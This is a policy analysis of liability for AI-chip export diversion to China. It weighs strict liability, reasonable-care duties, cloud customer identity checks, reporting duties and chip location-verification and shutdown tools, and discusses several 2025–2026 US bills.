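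Model weights, like bomb designs and unlike uranium, can be copied. Libya handed over its weapon designs and equipment, but investigators later found electronic bomb designs on computers belonging to members of the smuggling network that had supplied Libya. A treaty could require a state to delete a model, as the NPT forbids a state to seek help in making a bomb, but inspectors would have as much trouble as BIS in checking that no copy remained. For weights, the most important duties are therefore the supplier's duty to protect them and the recipient's promise not to take them.

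## Where should the burden fall?

Many lawyers and economists would place liability on whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, a party the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the "cheapest cost avoider" in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). People who accept this principle can still disagree about AI chips, because they disagree about who can detect diversion at the lowest cost. The chip designer can change the software on every chip it makes but doesn't know who rents the chips, while the data center operator sees every account but doesn't see chips that are diverted before they reach it.

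### Strict liability for the chip maker

Hardly anyone argues that Nvidia should pay whenever one of its chips reaches a forbidden recipient, regardless of what Nvidia knew. Supporters of compulsory tracking come closest to that view. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren as saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Such a rule would make somebody responsible for the tag, but not for every diversion.

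One argument for strict liability is that the maker can prevent diversion more easily than its resellers can. Nvidia can add a location check to its software once and use it on millions of chips, while hundreds of resellers would each have to check their own customers. Nvidia also chooses its distributors. Strict liability would give it a reason to use these powers even when no one could prove what it knew. As the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980, strict liability also gives sellers a reason to cut back sales that remain risky after every reasonable check, which liability for carelessness alone does not.

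The main objection to holding the maker liable is that it can see little of what happens to its chips after it sells them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a few large distributors supplying a much larger network of small resellers around the world, and concludes that following every chip's paperwork through that network is not feasible. If no check could have caught a forger three sales away, liability works like a tax, and Nvidia's easiest response is to turn away small or new buyers, including honest ones. This objection is strong against liability for every outcome, but much weaker against a strict duty to build in a location check and run it, which the maker can do.

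### When is a fine large enough?

Strict liability changes behavior only if the expected penalty exceeds the profit. Suppose a seller earns a margin m on a sale worth V, for a profit of mV. The maximum civil fine for a large sale is 2V. If the chance of paying that fine is p, the expected fine is 2pV, which exceeds the profit only when p is greater than m/2.

In the hypothetical sale, a server maker with a 10 percent margin earns $3 million on the $30 million order. On average, a 5 percent chance of a $60 million fine cancels out that profit. A seller with a 70 percent margin, close to Nvidia's, would earn $21 million on an order of the same size, so the chance of paying the fine would have to exceed 35 percent to outweigh the profit.

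BIS seldom imposes the maximum, and smaller fines raise these thresholds quickly.

| Fine as a share of the sale | Chance of paying needed at a 10% margin | Chance of paying needed at a 70% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 200% (the maximum) | 5% | 35% |
| 100% | 10% | 70% |
| 50% (about what Integra paid) | 20% | Even a certain fine is too small |
| 3% (about what GlobalFoundries paid) | Even a certain fine is too small | Even a certain fine is too small |

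The same threshold decides whether a seller has any reason to investigate. Suppose the server maker thinks there is a one in five chance that the $30 million order will go to China, and a 4 percent chance that BIS would catch and fine it if so. Selling without asking carries an expected fine of $480,000. Investigating, and refusing the order if it is bound for China, would cost the server maker $600,000 in expected profit, so it does better not to investigate even if investigating is free. If the chance of a fine rises to 10 percent, the expected fine is $1.2 million, and an investigation is worth up to $600,000.

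This calculation leaves out consequences that matter more than the fine to a large company. Executives can go to prison, and BIS can cancel licenses or export privileges. If losing them would cost a company $1 billion in future profit, a 1 percent chance of losing them has an expected cost of $10 million, more than three times the server maker's profit on the order. The share price can also collapse, as Super Micro's did after prosecutors charged its co-founder.

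The calculation also overstates Nvidia's temptation to sell to a suspicious buyer when chips are scarce. If Nvidia could sell the same GPUs to someone else at the same price, it would lose almost no profit by refusing the suspicious buyer.

Delay has the opposite effect. If BIS collects a fine five years after the sale, and the seller discounts future money by 10 percent a year, each dollar of the fine is worth only 62 cents at the time of the sale. The thresholds at the maximum fine then rise from 5 to 8 percent and from 35 to 56 percent. Salespeople may care even less about a distant penalty, since they earn their commissions now and may have left the company before it arrives.

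Fines therefore do little to deter high-margin sellers unless BIS catches many violations or threatens their future business. They don't deter a front company with no assets, because it can't pay them.

### A duty of reasonable care

BIS tried to adopt a form of this answer in 2004, when it proposed judging a supplier by what a reasonable person in its position would have known. Its officials still talk in these terms when they tell fined companies to be more vigilant. The assumption is that each party can easily check the transactions it handles, and that most diversion leaves signs a careful seller would notice before shipment.

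Avellar and Grunewald describe more careful checks for risky sales. The seller would collect the names of the buyer's owners and directors and the addresses of its data centers, then run them through commercial databases that trace hidden corporate links. Independent auditors accredited by BIS could confirm that sellers had done this, though no accreditation system exists yet. Avellar and Grunewald rate these checks as only moderately effective, because a skilled smuggler can stay out of the databases and the checks don't reveal what happens to the chips after the sale.

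A seller would have more reason to pay for such checks if they protected it from liability. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies licensed by the government certify AI developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. The proposal concerns claims by injured people, not export penalties, but BIS could similarly protect certified chip sellers from penalties when a buyer deceives them.

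Sellers can come to rely on certificates instead of taking care themselves. Prosecutors allege that a Super Micro manager arranged a "friendly" auditor for the Southeast Asian buyer, and private certifiers that compete for clients would also have an incentive to be lenient. Ball includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to win business. For chips, BIS could choose the auditor and have the seller pay. The duty would also need to be specific, because a court that already knows the chips reached China will find it easy to conclude that a reasonable seller should have noticed.

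### Identity checks by cloud providers

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring US companies that rent out computing power to verify the identity of their foreign customers, including the people who ultimately own them. The companies would also have had to make their foreign resellers do the same, and to report foreign customers that trained large AI models capable of helping with cyberattacks. President Trump had ordered the identity checks in January 2021 to stop hackers from hiding behind American servers. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI added the reports on model training.

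The argument for placing the burden on the provider is that it already has a contract with the customer, takes the customer's payments and can see how many chips the customer uses. Asking the customer one more question takes little effort compared with having officials in Washington search for that customer. Ansari describes a related proposal in which providers count each customer's chip-hours and receive a warning as the total nears a legal limit, without looking at the customer's data or code.

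Cloud and hosting companies objected to the cost, particularly for small firms, and to collecting identity documents from people who had done nothing suspicious. They also warned that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States. A more basic objection is that an identity check covers only the customer who opens the account. A restricted company can use a front or, as Ansari points out, split its work among several providers so that none of them sees the total.

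The proposal never took effect. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and a year later Representative Josh Gottheimer drafted a bill to make the identity checks compulsory. The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would have required American providers to tell intelligence agencies when an entity linked to certain foreign countries used their services.

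The Cloud Security Act, which Gottheimer introduced in June 2026 with John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House's China committee, is much milder. Federal privacy law generally forbids cloud companies to give the government their customers' content or records. According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), the bill would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries. Its official title mentions only exceptions "for notifications to the United States Government", according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), although Moolenaar said in the press release that it would "require" providers to verify their users. The House referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee on June 30, and it is not one of the chip bills that negotiators have agreed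 to attach to the annual defense bill.

The Cloud Security Act would remove the risk that a provider breaks privacy law by reporting a customer it suspects. That is useful, but the Act would give providers no new duty, so it would not address those that choose not to ask about their customers.

The Remote Access Security Act would put a heavier burden on providers. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Wise, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). It would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could regulate access to controlled items through cloud services. Commerce could require a license when remote use might pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

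Under the November 2026 rule, BIS has to treat a forbidden rental as a transfer of chips. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate the rental itself, which would remove much of the doubt about its authority over operators that haven't transferred any chips. It would also give BIS a firmer basis for charging a tenant that lies to get access. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that JPMorgan analysts expect the government might have to make Asian cloud companies verify their customers and obtain licenses.

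The Senate has not passed the bill, but part of its purpose may become law through the final defense bill. Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act, which is due to be included, contains provisions against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centers. The White House added those provisions, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

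### Punishing the people who lie

Nvidia's public defense implies that the smugglers should be liable. Jensen Huang told senators that diversion happens among customers far down the chain. In October, the company called the diversion found so far insignificant next to the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). American prosecutors have also focused on people accused of forging documents and inventing buyers, and Singapore's fraud charges rest on the same idea.

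Holding the liar liable has the strongest claim to fairness, because the liar already knows where the chips are going. The threat of prison also works on a broker whose company cannot pay a fine.

But a liar who stays in China or Taiwan may never stand trial, and another broker can replace one who goes to prison. If only liars were liable, a deceived seller would keep the $3 million or $21 million it earned on the order and have no financial reason to ask for better evidence next time. Prosecuting deceivers is necessary, but it works best alongside some duty on the seller that makes deception harder.

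### A duty to report in place of liability

Suppliers often learn about diversion after the sale, too late to refuse that order but perhaps in time to stop the next one. A reporting duty makes sense if suppliers can easily spot signs of diversion and the government is better placed to investigate them. If reporting also protected suppliers from liability, fear of liability would not lead them to hide what they found.

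No bill before Congress goes that far. The original version of U.S. Senator Tom Cotton's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required licensed exporters to promptly report "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with. Exporters would still have been liable for their own violations.

Banking shows the appeal of reporting and its main weakness. US banks must report suspicious transactions, and the law protects them from lawsuits by the customers they report. They file more than four million reports a year, partly because failing to report is riskier for them than reporting too much. BIS is a small agency, and Avellar and Grunewald say the $450 million the Trump administration requested for it in fiscal year 2027 would not fully close the gap in its resources. If BIS received a report every time a GPU went offline, it could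 miss the few reports that mattered.

Immunity for reporting would let a careless seller keep its profit, as would full immunity for a prompt shut-off. Reporting therefore makes more sense as an added duty than as a replacement for liability.

The Chip Security Act has moved in that direction. The 2025 bill would have required an exporter to report only when it had evidence that something was wrong. A later version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would let Commerce demand a report whenever a security mechanism "fails to confirm" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. A missing signal from the chip could therefore be enough, though the owner would get reasonable time to repair or verify the mechanism.

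The 2026 text would also spread the burden by letting Commerce require anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips to supply information for a government record of where each chip is and who uses it. A breach of the Act would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act. A foundry would be exempt from the security requirements unless it also designed the chips.

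Representative Bill Huizenga offered that text for the House defense bill in June, but the version the House passed had no comparable provisions, according to Kasanmascheff. The Senate's version included the Chip Security Act. On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval negotiators needed to attach it to the final package, Eastland reports. Congress still has to pass the package. The agreed measure would have Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, so some owners may be able to comply by counting their chips.

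### What the tools can show, and what they can stop

The kind of location check Avellar and Grunewald describe times a chip's reply to a message from a landmark, a trusted server at a known place. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, which proves that the reply came from that chip. The longer the reply takes, the farther away the chip may be. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a landmark in Osaka within two milliseconds, round trip, is at most about 200 kilometers away by cable. A chip in Shanghai would need almost 14 milliseconds.

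Researchers have built a basic version of this tracking method for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at less than $1 million for the chip software, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Even $12.5 million is less than the $21 million a seller would make on one $30 million order at a 70 percent margin. A September 2026 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, found this the cheapest of the tracking methods, according to Infobae.

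The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said the company put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Nvidia later decided to require tracking software from some cloud customers, which makes his account easier to believe.

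The location check is feasible, but a smuggler can evade it by delaying a chip's reply to hide its location, exploiting unusually fast private connections, or taking control of a landmark. The check also doesn't work on a server in a crate, because the chip must be running and connected. Avellar and Grunewald's rating of the method as highly effective is their judgment, not the result of a test against smugglers.

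For other cases, they suggest that BIS pick chips at random by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or similar office. If an operator had diverted a tenth of its GPUs, a request for 20 would include at least one missing chip 88 percent of the time. Replica servers would not help unless the smuggler could also fake the chips. The burden on an honest operator would be small, since data centers already replace broken GPUs. One fleet of 1,056 replaced about 0.45 percent a year.

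Neither method shows who is using a chip. To find out, Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing the computing power each customer receives, using billing records and logs of which machines the customer had. The cloud provider would multiply the number of chips by their speed, the time they were used and the share of their capacity in use, then report each customer's total to BIS or an accredited auditor. But to enforce the November 2026 rule, BIS would need to know the largest number of chips a customer held at once. Twice-yearly reports would also be too slow to stop a customer that trains a model in a month and leaves.

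Software can reveal some of what a customer is doing. Ansari reports that classifiers using signals such as power consumption and network traffic identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. No one has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. They would also be of limited use in policing the exception for recommender systems, since companies train those too.

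Remote disabling is the only one of these tools that would stop a diverted chip from working. The 2025 Senate bill would have required Commerce to study ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function, but the 2026 House text says nothing in it directs Commerce to require a "kill switch". According to Infobae, Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year, requiring each advanced chip to confirm that it has a license before going online.

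For chips with a usage allowance, Ansari describes a design that would scatter thousands of small security blocks across each chip. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. Another design would put one guard processor in a sealed enclosure, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. Neither design had a working prototype at the time of the study.

The strongest objection to an off switch is that an attacker could use it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the same chips run in American government, military and business systems, where a flaw in the security mechanism could reveal their location or let an enemy shut them down. An off switch is much riskier than a location check, which at worst would leak location data or give a false reading. That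 justifies requiring location checks now and waiting for better evidence on disabling chips.

### More tools, less excuse

Better tools would make it harder for a supplier to credibly claim ignorance, even if Congress left the definition of knowledge alone. Suppose Nvidia's system shows that a GPU sold for use in Osaka keeps taking 15 milliseconds to answer the Osaka landmark. If an employee sees this and Nvidia sends the customer more chips without asking why, BIS can infer knowledge from conscious disregard. If managers tell staff to stop reading the alerts, BIS can call it willful avoidance.

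It is harder to say what a supplier should have known if it never installed the tool. A federal appeals court faced a similar question in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after tugboats lost their barges in a storm. Most tugs did not carry reliable radios, but the court held the owner liable because a radio would have picked up the storm warnings. It reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A seller that refused a cheap location check would face the same argument under a duty of reasonable care. Under the current definition of knowledge, the seller has a better defense, because failing to look for a fact is not the same as deliberately avoiding it.

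This gives a supplier a reason not to check where its chips are. Every alert from a location-checking tool could become evidence against it, while a supplier without the tool can still plead ignorance. Strict liability removes that advantage because ignorance is no defense. A law that makes every supplier install the tool also removes it, which is a good argument for the Chip Security Act even if location checks catch only some smugglers.

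Smaller companies could suffer if the law ignores who holds the location data. A reseller in Thailand may have no access to Nvidia's records, and a server maker may see only what Nvidia chooses to share. BIS should not presume that either knew what the records showed. If Commerce builds its own record of chip locations, as the 2026 House text allows, the government may know about a diversion before the seller does. A seller charged over a later shipment to the same buyer could then ask why no one had warned it.
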